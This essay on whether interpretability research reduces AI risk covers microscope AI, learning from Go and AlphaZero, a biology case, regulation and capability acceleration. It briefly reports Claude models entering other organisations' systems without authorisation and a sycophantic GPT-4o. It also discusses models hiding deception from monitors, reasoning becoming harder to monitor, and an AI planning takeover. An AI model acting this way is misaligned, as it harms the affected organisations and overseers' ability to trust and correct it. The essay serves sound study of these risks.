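Olah mostly agreed with an essay by the writer Gwern, which argues that systems that act will outcompete tools. But he complained that a community so worried about races to the bottom had accepted too readily that someone must build agents. He could imagine the field turning towards understanding its models, or a coalition with a long lead using microscope AI for some time, perhaps until it had learned to align agents. Nanda's discussion group was less hopeful and gave microscope AI one of its lowest ratings.

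Hubinger thought that whether learning from a model could replace deploying it depended on the job. Better human understanding doesn't provide fine motor control, and paying a person to make every small decision would cost too much. But better understanding might be enough for jobs with a few important decisions, such as a chief executive's, where employing a human adds little expense and other people may prefer to negotiate with one. People might also use what they learned to build safer systems for the remaining jobs.

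He expected powerful predictors to be affordable, but didn't know how much it would cost to extract what they had learned. Cammarata is optimistic about this in his informal 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. His working hypothesis is that people can now understand most neurons in models of up to trillions of parameters without first untangling superposition. Even if he is right, knowing what each neuron responds to is only a first step toward recovering what a model has learned about a disease.

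### What Go players learned from the outside

Board games are a natural test, because programs play far better than people and researchers can measure whether people improve. Filan considered Go in his review of *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. Programs stronger than AlphaGo, which had beaten a top professional in 2016, had been freely available for a couple of years. Players had changed their opinions of corner openings after seeing the programs' moves, and they used the programs' estimated chances of winning to review their own games. But Filan knew of no new Go knowledge that had come from studying a program's internals. As far as he knew, nobody could even say whether the programs understood the mathematics of the late endgame, the one part of Go with a satisfactory theory. He wasn't sure whether people had tried to learn from the internals and failed, or had barely tried.

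Later work confirms how much players can learn from programs without looking inside them. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how strongly the fates of different groups and regions on the board depend on one another. In professional games, this dependence was roughly stable from 1980 to 2007. It then rose, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and settled at a level higher than before the rise and closer to that of engines. The rise began before AlphaGo, around when earlier strong programs appeared, so AlphaGo can't explain all of it.

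Researchers had also begun to examine the networks. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) tested whether probes could find terms from human commentary in two Go networks, which reveals what the networks share with people, but nothing new to them. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, looked for patterns that people might not know. They studied the part of the program KataGo that estimates who is winning, and measured how much a set of stones matters beyond the effects of its smaller subsets. For two stones, the measure is

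I = v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

where v is White's advantage according to the network. With invented values of 1.0, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, I is 0.6, so the stones are worth much more together than separately. The researchers considered ten stones at a time and found that 80% to 85% of the possible combinations had a negligible effect. Professional players judged that many of the important patterns fitted normal understanding and that a few contradicted it. This is some progress on Filan's challenge, but the method works by removing stones and recording the network's output, so it hardly counts as reading the internals.

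### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Chess has produced stronger evidence. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned the game entirely by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022; first released in 2021) used linear probes to look for concepts that people had already defined, such as whether a player can capture the enemy queen. The probes found many of these concepts, and could detect most of them after about 32,000 of a million training steps. As AlphaZero grew stronger, however, its representation of threats matched a conventional engine's definition less closely.

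*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar drift within a single network of grandmaster strength. Human concepts could be read with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers but only 50% to 65% from deeper ones. Olah had guessed in 2019 that AlphaGo Zero, a Go program also trained by self-play, must have abstractions that human players lack, and hoped that people could understand them with effort. The drift fits that guess, although human concepts may also be harder to read from deeper layers because those layers are involved in choosing a move.

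Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for such abstractions. They had released a preprint in October 2023. AlphaZero combines a network with a search through possible continuations, so for any position the researchers could compare the line of play it preferred with lines it rejected. They recorded the network's internal state at each step t, calling it z⁺ on the preferred line and z⁻ on a rejected one. They then looked for a vector v with as few non-zero entries as possible for which

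v·z⁺ₜ > v·z⁻ₜ at every step t

Such a vector represents something that AlphaZero's plan increases. For something the plan avoids, the inequality is reversed. To favour advanced ideas, the researchers started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves.

Most of the vectors were useless or already familiar, so they had to pass two tests:

1. Teachability: the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. A good concept helped it more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games did. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
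2. Novelty: they tried to rebuild each vector from directions found in AlphaZero's games and from directions found in grandmasters' games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's directions consistently gave the smaller error, which removed 27.1% of the remainder.

Only about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both tests. The second test shows only that the games of strong players express the idea less well, not that no person ever had it.

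Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts. Next they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
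| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Schut and colleagues report individual gains of 6 to 42 percentage points, though the smallest gain is 9 points when calculated from the counts. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. In one puzzle, the grandmaster made a natural developing move with a bishop. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. That weakness made a later queen sacrifice work.

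The result is impressive given how little room world champions have to improve, but it doesn't establish that they learned these particular concepts. The puzzles in the last round may have been easier, and the training may have just encouraged the players to look for strange moves, a possibility that Schut and colleagues raise. When they taught the earlier AlphaZero, they controlled for general improvement by also training it on random positions, but they had no such comparison for the grandmasters.

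No one translated the vectors into words either. AlphaZero's internals determined which positions the grandmasters saw, and the grandmasters then learned from its moves, as Go players had been doing for years. This required less interpretation of the internals than looking up a language's grammar inside Google Translate would.

An obvious alternative to inspecting a game engine's internals is to have a general language model explain its moves. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, found that leading models do this badly when asked directly. They scored explanations by whether their ideas also distinguished good from bad positions among those the model had not seen. Claude Fable 5 scored 3.1% when asked directly, and 29.6% when it first proposed general chess ideas as short programs and kept those that occurred more often in winning positions than in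 losing ones. This method never reads the engine's internals, and it also works for Go. Titled players preferred its explanations to the direct ones in 59.9% of 232 choices, but the margin of error includes an even split. Language models have therefore not yet replaced the microscope in chess, but studying behaviour can evidently achieve part of what it was meant to do.

### From game programs to biology

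In January 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire described a case closer to what Byrnes had in mind. It examined Pleiades, a model that can detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. Pleiades has 7 billion parameters, according to the biotechnology publication GEN, and its developer, Prima Mente, trained it on 1.9 trillion tokens of data about DNA and its chemical marks. Goodfire found that the model relied mainly on patterns in fragment length. It then built a simple classifier that used only length and reached an AUROC of 0.78.

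The second step makes this more than a fact about Pleiades, because people can understand the simple classifier and test it without the model. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page reports that the classifier also worked on an independent group of patients. Goodfire calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse engineering a large pretrained model. However, the study was a pilot, and it found a sign of Alzheimer's without explaining what causes the disease.

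Interpretability can only recover knowledge that a model gained in training, and other models contain less of it than researchers hoped. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) lists 82,525 features in Geneformer and 24,527 in scGPT, two models of gene activity in single cells. Many features correspond to known biology, but the models contain little information about how particular genes switch others on and off. When one of these controlling genes changed, the features that responded mostly reflected the cell's new overall state.

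These cases challenge Olah's view that understanding a model implies understanding its data. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) calls the record of such discoveries mixed and objects that interpretability is about "the *model*, not the *world*". Ordinary training rewards accurate predictions but doesn't require the model to organise its knowledge as a scientist would. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, likewise conclude that a mechanism inside a model can suggest a hypothesis about the world, but establishing it takes outside evidence. Goodfire's second group of patients is evidence of this kind, since it makes it less likely that the fragment lengths reflected, say, how one clinic had handled its samples.

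### Microscopes in a world of agents

Olah hoped people might use microscopes instead of agents, but this has not happened. Companies now deploy agents widely, as he expected they would by default. The chess and biology studies can't show that microscopes would have been competitive, because each addressed a single narrow question and took specialists a lot of work.

The AlphaZero and Pleiades examples also leave the safety argument untested. AlphaZero is an agent, trained by reinforcement learning to win games, so it lacked the property that Byrnes considered essential. Pleiades is a predictor, but nobody needed to worry that it would manipulate its readers. Researchers did not have to show that either model was free of hidden optimisation before they trusted what they found in it.

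The Alzheimer's study achieves a small part of the original aim. A clinic that adopted the fragment-length test would not have to trust Pleiades or even run it. If people could extract knowledge this cleanly from much more capable models, they could sometimes use a simple tool they understand for tasks that would otherwise require an agent they don't understand. That would reduce risk only in the tasks where they used the tool instead of the agent.

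## Trust, norms, regulation and the risk of speeding up AI

Several arguments on Nanda's list assume that interpretability would reduce risk by changing what rivals, regulators or sceptical researchers do. That requires those people to believe the findings, whereas a developer can act on a flaw it finds in its own model even if nobody else is convinced. Nanda's discussion group had ranked cooperation and regulation last. One reader who scored the list separately was much keener on interpretability as a way to build trust, but did not explain why.

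The entries are only a sentence or two long, so they don't specify what the tools would have to show, or to whom. The table adds these details.

| Argument | Who has to accept the result | What the tools must show |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | A rival developer | The model in actual use has no dangerous goal |
| Norms | Customers, investors and the public | Inspection is cheap and informative enough that skipping it looks careless |
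| Regulation | A regulator, and perhaps a court | The model meets a fixed standard, and a second auditor would agree |
| Persuading sceptics, or slowing down | Researchers, executives and governments who doubt the danger | At least one real model misleads people in pursuit of its own goal |
| Cultural shift | Machine learning researchers | Understanding a model explains things they already care about |

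### Trust between rivals

Shah came to think that audits might weaken the motive to race, and mutual inspection could do the same. But a company that inspects a rival's model needs to be able to rely on a clean result, which requires worst-case transparency. It also needs to know that the rival is running the model it inspected and has no other, and interpretability tools can't establish either. Companies will also be reluctant to hand over their weights, because anyone who has them can run the model.

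Inspection might also reveal how far ahead a rival is. A commenter on Nanda's list cited a mathematical model of an AI race in which extra information has irregular effects on safety spending, because a developer that learns where its competitors stand may speed up or slow down. Another commenter replied that the tools would reveal nothing unless companies used them and published the results, and thought it quite plausible that this wouldn't happen even if the tools existed. The first commenter thought that transparency rules or industrial espionage might make the results public anyway.

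### Inspection as a norm or a legal duty

A norm of inspecting models before release could develop without anyone defining what counts as passing. If interpretability tools become easy to use, customers may come to regard inspection as part of due diligence, though a superficial inspection might satisfy them. A regulator, by contrast, has to define what counts as passing, and companies will then optimise for that definition, so the standard is open to Goodharting.

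In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described what such an inspection might eventually look like. He hoped for the equivalent of an MRI scan for models, with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. Developers would scan a model, train it to fix the problems they found, and scan it again. He expected such formal tests to become a key part of how Anthropic decides whether to release its most capable models.

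In the essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He personally bet strongly that within five to ten years it would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI. He worried that this might be too late, since he thought AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. The evidence published by December 2026 falls well short of the 2027 goal. In *AuditBench*, for instance, tools that read a model's internals helped with only some of the planted behaviours.

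Amodei did not want governments to mandate the scans yet, because it wasn't clear what a law should require. He proposed making companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from each other, and outsiders could see which ones were behaving more responsibly. This would support a norm of inspecting models more than it would regulate them, since a company that inspected nothing would only have to say so. Some laws already require explanations, and Amodei gave the example of mortgage assessments, where this requirement prevents the use of opaque models. But explaining why a bank refused a loan is very different from providing evidence that a model isn't deceiving its developer.

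In the United States, AI companies have committed to outside audits before the scans are available. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with four layers of oversight. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that each company should have internal controls (its own procedures) to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an independent auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and a board committee to oversee all three. Mascellino mentions no duty to examine the inside of a model.

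On 3 December the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The announcement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, doesn't specify whether auditors should read a model's internals or test its behaviour, so an auditor could apparently do either, or mainly review the company's procedures. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) adds that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) says the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

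Nanda's entry on regulation assumed that auditing tools would make better rules possible. The accord instead puts the rules before the tools. This could create demand for better tools, but it could also make audits without them the accepted standard, which would give companies less reason to pay for deeper audits.

### Evidence that could change minds

Convincing sceptics requires less capable tools, because one well-documented deceptive model would be enough. Such a case might matter because, in Amodei's view, nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in truly real-world conditions, partly because nobody could catch a model in the act of thinking deceitful thoughts. That left theoretical arguments, which some people find compelling and others "laughably unconvincing". He sympathised with both reactions and thought this might be why the debate had become so polarised.

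Most of the people who need convincing can't check the evidence. They would have to trust researchers' interpretation of a feature or a circuit, which a critic can dispute. Deception that researchers planted in a model is also unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts that it arises by itself. A commenter on Nanda's list was more hopeful about explaining the general problem. In the commenter's experience, people with no technical background easily grasp that companies use systems they don't understand, but see ELK or hidden optimisers as thought experiments.

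So far, governments seem to have been influenced more by how models behave than by what researchers have found inside them. Under the accord, companies should make sure that their models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways. Mascellino notes that this wording followed disclosures by three of the signatories, including four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. The timing doesn't prove that the incidents caused the commitment, but people could see why the incidents were alarming without interpretability tools. Interpretability might still help by showing whether such an action came from carelessness or from a goal the model was hiding.

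Developers may also release a model despite good evidence that it is flawed. Another commenter on the list predicted that at least one developer would release a model that was mostly useful but not completely aligned. The commenter's example was OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, which the company was rolling out even though it drew nurses as women and chief executives as men. This shows that a developer can know about a fault and still release the model, but not that developers would ignore a serious warning, because a biased picture is much less frightening than a model that plans to harm people.

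Developers also need time to act on a warning. Amodei argued that American controls on chip exports to China could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it to make interpretability reliable before building the most powerful systems. If the United States and China reached those systems at the same time, he expected geopolitical pressure to make any slowdown "essentially impossible". On that view, a shocking discovery inside a model would do little by itself to slow a developer without a lead.

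### A field that notices its own ignorance

Olah hoped interpretability would gradually change what machine learning researchers regard as normal. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* illustrates this with bridges. People who have only seen bridges built by piling up wood may see no special danger in a bigger pile. Once they have watched an engineer work out the loads on one bridge, they will notice when nobody has done so for the next. Similarly, researchers who came to understand part of their models might find the rest alarming. Unusually, this argument needs only partial success. Partial success might even work best, since the argument depends on people seeing how much they don't know.

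Researchers first have to take up interpretability. Olah thought it could attract researchers without the computing power to train the largest models, because it had plenty of easy discoveries left and resembled traditional science. He also hoped to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, who already knew how to study circuits. His journal *Distill* was meant to give such work academic credit. Filan, reviewing the post about a year later, thought the effort was still too large for the reward.

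The shift was far from complete in 2025. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, describes interpretability researchers as used to scepticism or dismissal. He wanted them to win over more of their colleagues with concrete improvements to models, and to diversify away from AI safety.

Olah had met the same attitude in 2018, when he asked machine learning researchers at leading groups what would make them care about interpretability. Almost all wanted it to suggest steps for improving their models. He concluded that interpretability would accelerate a lot once it could do this, but would also start to help capabilities. Making interpretability useful for improving models is therefore the easiest way to get the cultural shift, and also the way most likely to speed up AI.

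### The case against understanding

A commenter on Nanda's list objected that a cultural shift toward understanding models could speed up AI. Researchers who understood their models better might run better experiments, or find and remove whatever was limiting performance. Nanda had also asked, half-jokingly, when understanding a black box could fail to help. Another commenter replied that a theory of impact should also explain why the expected benefits outweigh the harms, including a faster arrival of dangerous AI.

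The objection is strong because some of the benefits and harms have the same source. Olah pointed out that a typical experiment gives a researcher only one or two bits of information: whether the model's error went up or down. A researcher who understood the resulting model could learn orders of magnitude more. This force multiplier works just as well for someone who wants a more powerful model as for someone who wants a safer one.

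Olah accepted in 2019 that his research would probably speed up capabilities, but he was willing to bet that it would do more good than harm. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* gives his reasoning in two cases. If engineers who understand their models can beat automated trial and error, AI advances faster, but the field also moves towards deliberate design, which should help alignment considerably. If they can't, the field gains nothing from deliberate design, but AI doesn't advance faster either, and auditing is still useful.

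Raymond Arnold, commenting on the post, distrusted this as a "clever argument". He could imagine a world in which opaque AI never reaches general intelligence but moderately well understood designs do, without being reliable enough to align, so that a little understanding would be more dangerous than none. Hubinger replied that evolution had produced general intelligence by blind search, and that black-box methods were already quite powerful. He thought transparency would open up further routes to advanced AI that would be easier to align. If developers were going to take the shortest route anyway, making that route safer would help even if it also made the route shorter.

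Rohin Shah rejected the idea that Olah's argument was especially clever. He wrote that in most of science and engineering, people build useful things by understanding how the parts work, and things put together at random either fail or have side effects. The direct effect of understanding AI is therefore to make systems that do what people want. Arnold's worry also assumes that AI is still too weak to be dangerous and that understanding would make it capable but unsafe. If so, Shah thought, alignment would look nearly hopeless, because researchers would have to pass through that unsafe stage on the way to safety. He admitted that his view would be much less accurate if AI advanced in a sudden jump.

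Arnold's scenario has become less plausible since then. Companies have built very capable agents out of networks that nobody fully understands, so a lack of understanding has evidently not slowed them much. This does not affect the more ordinary worry that interpretability makes fast progress a little faster.

Steven Byrnes distinguished two kinds of knowledge. He thought that understanding the weights and activations of a particular trained model was great for safety, while understanding why a certain architecture or learning algorithm works well did a lot for capabilities and not much for safety. Olah replied that many people expect the first kind of knowledge to produce the second. His team had found a cluster of neurons in InceptionV1 that detect curved surfaces in three dimensions, which suggested adding neurons there to improve the model's handling of such surfaces. But someone else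 had got much better results by adding layers at random and trying a dozen other changes.

Olah was reassured by the large gap between deliberate design and trial and error, because it led him to expect significant benefits from interpretability well before it accelerated capabilities. The best example he could name of a capability gain from interpretability was a study of checkerboard patterns in generated images, which had mainly helped models do what people intended. He said he would be more cautious if interpretability already seemed to be speeding up capabilities.

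### Whether trial and error has stayed ahead

Potts lists cases where studying models has improved them, the earliest of which predates Olah's remark. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus developed a method for tracing a network's decisions and used it to find an image classifier that was the best of its time. Later, researchers improved image models by adding register tokens, blank extra inputs that a model can use as working space. Potts also says that careful study of transformers led to better ways to represent the position of words, which helped models handle much longer texts.

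The most relevant example for the safety debate is induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues studied partly for safety reasons. According to Potts, their discovery led to better state space models, including H3 and BASED. These models are an alternative to transformers and process text by updating a running summary of it. Research motivated by safety can therefore influence the design of new architectures, as Olah had said many people expected.

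These cases are evidence that interpretability has had some effect on capabilities, but they don't show that it has sped up AI by much. Potts defines the field broadly enough to include informal analysis that engineers would have done anyway, and he doesn't estimate how much later each improvement would have come without it. He thought safety gains, by contrast, came mostly from behavioural tests, adjustments to training and sound software design. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, its developers noticed the problem from its behaviour and, as far as the public knows, fixed it without any mechanistic analysis. If Potts is right, by 2025 interpretability had a clearer record of improving models than of making them safer.

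Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), expected interpretability research to become more dangerous as it succeeded. He still supported it and called it some of the best research that many people could advance in small steps. He guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. But if it ever became good enough to make a strategic difference, he expected researchers to stumble on serious capability gains before their work could save anyone, so they would need to stop publishing before then. He suggested that they share results freely within a network of people from different organisations who had promised not to use them to advance capabilities, though he thought it much more urgent to stop open publication of research aimed directly at capabilities.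 *the risk reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, a post from July 2023, names Soares and Hobbhahn among a growing number of researchers who had questioned whether the field was harmless.

Secrecy can also hold back interpretability research. One commenter on Soares's post argued that interpretability is partly a matter of building good tools, and that tools improve when thousands of people use them, complain and make small changes. The commenter preferred a world in which capabilities were six months further ahead but everyone could easily look inside their models. Another commenter knew of only two papers in which interpretability had improved language models, both recent and from one laboratory, but had heard that more might follow because trial and error gets expensive as models grow, so researchers may turn to interpretability for ideas. If they do, Olah's reassurance would weaken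 over time, even if it was right in 2019.

A list of capability gains can't settle the argument without an estimate of what the same research did for safety, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that dangerous AI is 120 months away and that solving alignment would take 132 months, a year too long. If interpretability made capability research 5% faster and alignment research 20% faster, dangerous AI would arrive after about 114 months and a solution after 110, in time. If it made capability research 15% faster instead, dangerous AI would arrive after about 104 months, and the same solution would be almost six months late. With these figures, interpretability makes the solution arrive in time only if it multiplies the speed of alignment research by at least 1.1 times as much as it does the speed of capability research. Real alignment work has no single finishing date, and nobody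 has measured either effect.

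## Whether the research is feasible and worth its cost

Every theory of how interpretability would improve safety assumes that people can reverse engineer large networks, and that doing so is a better use of effort than other work. Critics questioned both assumptions, and researchers who had defended the work have since changed their own research.

### Scaling beyond inspection by hand

In his review of *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Filan wrote that he did not expect the approach of Olah's team to scale. The team had by then published detailed work on vision models, which had meant inspecting neurons and weights by hand. He also doubted that more labour would be enough, because a network may use concepts that people could easily understand but store them in a form that people can't recover. People understand each other's concepts without much trouble, for example, but neuroscientists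 struggle to recover those concepts from the wiring and chemistry of a brain.

Sparse autoencoders have since removed much of the manual work, because they produce millions of candidate features without anyone inspecting individual neurons. They have done less to resolve the second doubt, because nobody knows how many of a model's concepts they miss.

Wei Dai asked whether readable code could be faithful to a network. Networks compute with continuous numbers, while a program such as the Linux kernel works in discrete steps, so he couldn't see how such code could reproduce a network exactly. He suggested trying the idea on a toy network of about 100 neurons. Gabriel Goh replied that rounding in computer arithmetic makes exact reproduction nearly impossible. Under his standard of equal accuracy, researchers could round weights and delete those that make no difference. He added that people can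 also understand numerical algorithms, such as SIFT, a standard method for finding matching points in photographs. His team was already working on a fairly sophisticated vision model.

Goh's standard suits an engineer who wants to know how a classifier works, but it is too loose for an audit. Suppose a classifier misbehaves on one image in a million, and researchers compare it with its readable version on 50,000 test images. The test has only about a 5% chance of including even one such image, so a readable version that left out the misbehaviour would usually pass.

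Olah answered doubts about feasibility mainly by pointing to past progress. As he remembered it, nobody in 2013 expected to understand vision models as well as researchers did by 2019, and many thought it impossible. Critics now told him that his approach would fail on models that were very large, used language, learned from rewards or planned ahead. He called this a reasonable concern but saw some risk that critics were raising the standard as the research progressed. He also admitted that his first three years or so included many dead ends, such as visualising very small networks. He said that aesthetics probably motivated him more than optimism did.

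Ben Pace, another commenter, noticed how much these judgements depended on personal experience. Olah had made progress and saw no principled reason why it should stop. Jessica Taylor had also tried to make machine learning systems understandable, but she had made little progress and saw no principled reason to expect success. Neither experience is strong evidence about the largest models.

Part of the work has since carried over to language models, where researchers have found readable features in large models and evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. But those who still hope to read a whole network like a program are working with tiny models. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer to study the spurious connections that arise when features share limited space. These connections would remain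 a problem even if researchers had a perfect list of features. Before this experiment, researchers at Anthropic had no trained transformer in which they could identify specific spurious connections and measure their effect on performance.

### Whether the insides would make sense

In *AGI Ruin* (June 2022), Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had any idea what was going on inside the giant matrices of numbers that make up a large model. He argued that pictures of where a layer directs its attention would not help people find out whether the model was planning to kill them. He also expected the model's concepts to be so alien that people might not understand them even if they could decode the numbers.

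The first claim slightly overstated the state of the field in 2022 and is less accurate now. Yudkowsky's example has held up better, because no tool can yet rule out such a plan. The evidence on alien concepts is mixed. Many features in language models correspond to familiar ideas, as one might expect of systems trained on human writing, but AlphaZero's concepts became less like human ones as it grew stronger.

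Nate Soares reviewed several alignment plans in July 2022 and argued that most neglected the central difficulty. He expected that an AI's abilities would at some point generalise far beyond its training, but that whatever had kept it aligned would not. If he is right, researchers could spend years explaining weaker models and still understand little about the first really dangerous one. Researchers' progress with language models is only weak evidence against this, because those models improved over years and researchers had time to adapt.

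In "We're not going to reverse-engineer the AI" (December 2022), Charlie Steiner wrote that any plan that relied on turning networks into detailed pseudocode should have very modest ambitions. A later commenter, who had worked on circuit complexity, gave a mathematical reason for similar pessimism. Even writing down what a general circuit does for every input takes exponential time. With 300 inputs that are each on or off, there are 2³⁰⁰ cases, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

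The mathematical point rules out checking every case, but researchers only need to understand the circuits that training produces, and some of these have turned out to be orderly, like the rotations that perform modular addition. Potts answers the general pessimism with a comparison to biology. Neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists have not given up. This comparison is slightly too favorable, because people designed the training procedure and not the algorithm it found. But researchers do have an advantage over biologists, since they can record everything a network does, rerun it and change any part.

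### Tools without users

In 2022 Räuker and colleagues surveyed more than 300 works on the inner structure of neural networks and judged the research largely unproductive. They wanted interpretability researchers to help engineers find and fix faults, and to agree on benchmarks for comparing how well different tools did this.

Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the survey, developed the criticism in a series of posts in 2023. He argued that interpretability tools didn't scale, relied too much on human effort and were rarely used together. He thought mechanistic interpretability researchers in particular favoured toy problems and hand-picked examples. He also warned against comparing methods only with others of the same class, because an engineer with a faulty model wants whichever method fixes it best, whether or not it is an interpretability tool.

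One example from the time is the safety filter in Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. The filter compared a numerical summary of each image with summaries of forbidden concepts, and blocked the image if the match was too close. The method was crude, but the developers evidently had no more convenient tool from interpretability research.

Benchmarks have since appeared, and some of the results support Casper. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* cites AxBench, which found that prompting and fine-tuning often control a language model's behaviour better than interpretability methods do. The paper attributes this shortfall to incentives as well as tools. Journals and conferences accept new methods without evidence that they help anyone, and reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as mere engineering. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions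 had at least one reviewer who described the work as insufficiently actionable.

Comparisons like AxBench are fair tests of interpretability as a way to control models. They are less informative about auditing, where a model's behaviour may mislead the developer. Prompting can make a model act honestly in a test without showing whether it was honest before.

### Segerie's case for other methods

In August 2023, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught courses on AI safety in France, wrote the most extensive attack on Nanda's list. He had directed many students to interpretability and now regretted it. He mainly argued that whatever people want to achieve with interpretability, they can probably achieve better without it.

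Segerie went through the list entry by entry and often concluded that interpretability was not the most direct way to reach the goal. He argued that people who want AI companies to cooperate should work on governance, and that those who want to know what future systems will do should read the latest conference papers. To make a classifier less biased, developers can add the kinds of people missing from its training data. He thought that if DeepMind announced it had discovered deception in a language model, it would probably have done so with ordinary prompting.

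He also observed that interpretability usually explained surprises after someone had found them another way. Researchers saw grokking first and reverse engineered it later. Induction appeared suddenly too, but this was visible in a model's ability to copy random sequences, so he thought behavioural tests had revealed it and interpretability had only explained the mechanism. One reader thought this objection missed the point, since nobody claimed that existing tools could predict the future, only that much better ones might.

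Segerie worried that partial understanding would give people a false sense of control. He recalled spending five hours on the mathematics of induction heads and then feeling that he understood far more than he did. He also thought that even complete success would leave other dangers, including a failure to coordinate. In his view, the field as a whole encouraged the idea that someone must build dangerous AI and then align it, and he thought it better to prevent the danger in the first place.

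His figures on opportunity cost came from training programmes. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA, an advanced course for people entering AI safety, were on interpretability. At one organisation's hackathons, interpretability attracted 3.12 times as many participants as other technical subjects. An ARENA organiser objected that the projects were meant to teach engineering and teamwork, not to advance safety research. Another reader thought beginners chose interpretability because it was almost the only work they could do productively. Both replies explain why the subject was popular, but neither shows that the people who stay in it should be working on it.

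Segerie preferred reading a model's written reasoning to interpretability as a safeguard against deception. He expected that the first AI of roughly human ability would have to write out many of the steps to plan a takeover. He gave a set of hypotheses of this kind a probability of about 60%, while Fabien Roger, who had formulated them, gave them 20%. Hubinger replied that a deceptive model need not write its deception down legibly. He agreed that detecting deception with interpretability was very hard, but thought the alternatives were harder.

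More recent evidence has weakened the case for Segerie's preferred alternative. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Segerie could answer that this is why developers should deliberately keep models reasoning in plain language, as he also recommended. That is harder to do if models learn to manage without written reasoning as they improve.

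### Whether science needs a plan

Richard Ngo objected to judging research by its planned uses. He wrote that nobody could have described what electricity would be good for before anyone understood it, and that Galileo could hardly have justified astronomy by its practical benefits. He thought alignment researchers spent too much time reasoning backwards from a desired outcome and too little following lines of work that give useful feedback. Interpretability seemed to him the best route to a principled understanding of deep learning, which he considered reason enough to pursue it. He agreed, however, that too many junior researchers were probably choosing it.

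Segerie replied that this argument would justify almost any research. He still wanted to know why the benefits should outweigh the harms, and why the problem was tractable. Another commenter pointed out that people who want a principled theory of deep learning could work on one directly. Mathematicians already had partial theories, and interpretability could show where each one failed. Ngo answered that a useful theory must connect networks to the structure of the world they learn about. He thought the existing mathematics helped little with this, while the work on superposition and induction heads had already uncovered fundamental phenomena.

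Rohin Shah took a more practical position. He described the interpretability work at Google DeepMind mainly as a bet on new affordances, meaning things researchers would become able to do and could then build into other safety methods. In debate, for example, where AI systems criticise each other's arguments, a debater might also criticise what its opponent was thinking. A tool might identify the consideration that determined a model's decision, so that testers could design cases in which that consideration changed. Shah rarely chose daily work by reasoning backwards from such uses, because he thought nobody could predict which would become possible. But he liked testing tools on practical tasks, since researchers who don't really understand a model will fail at them.

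Shah also questioned whether Segerie should have singled out interpretability. Segerie had complained that it could speed up capabilities and that models might learn to fool the tools, but both complaints apply to almost any technique for building aligned models. If they were decisive, Shah argued, Segerie should have opposed alignment research in general and called for a long pause. Segerie acknowledged that he considered most alignment work less important than governance. They therefore disagreed partly about how soon people would have to rely on technical solutions.

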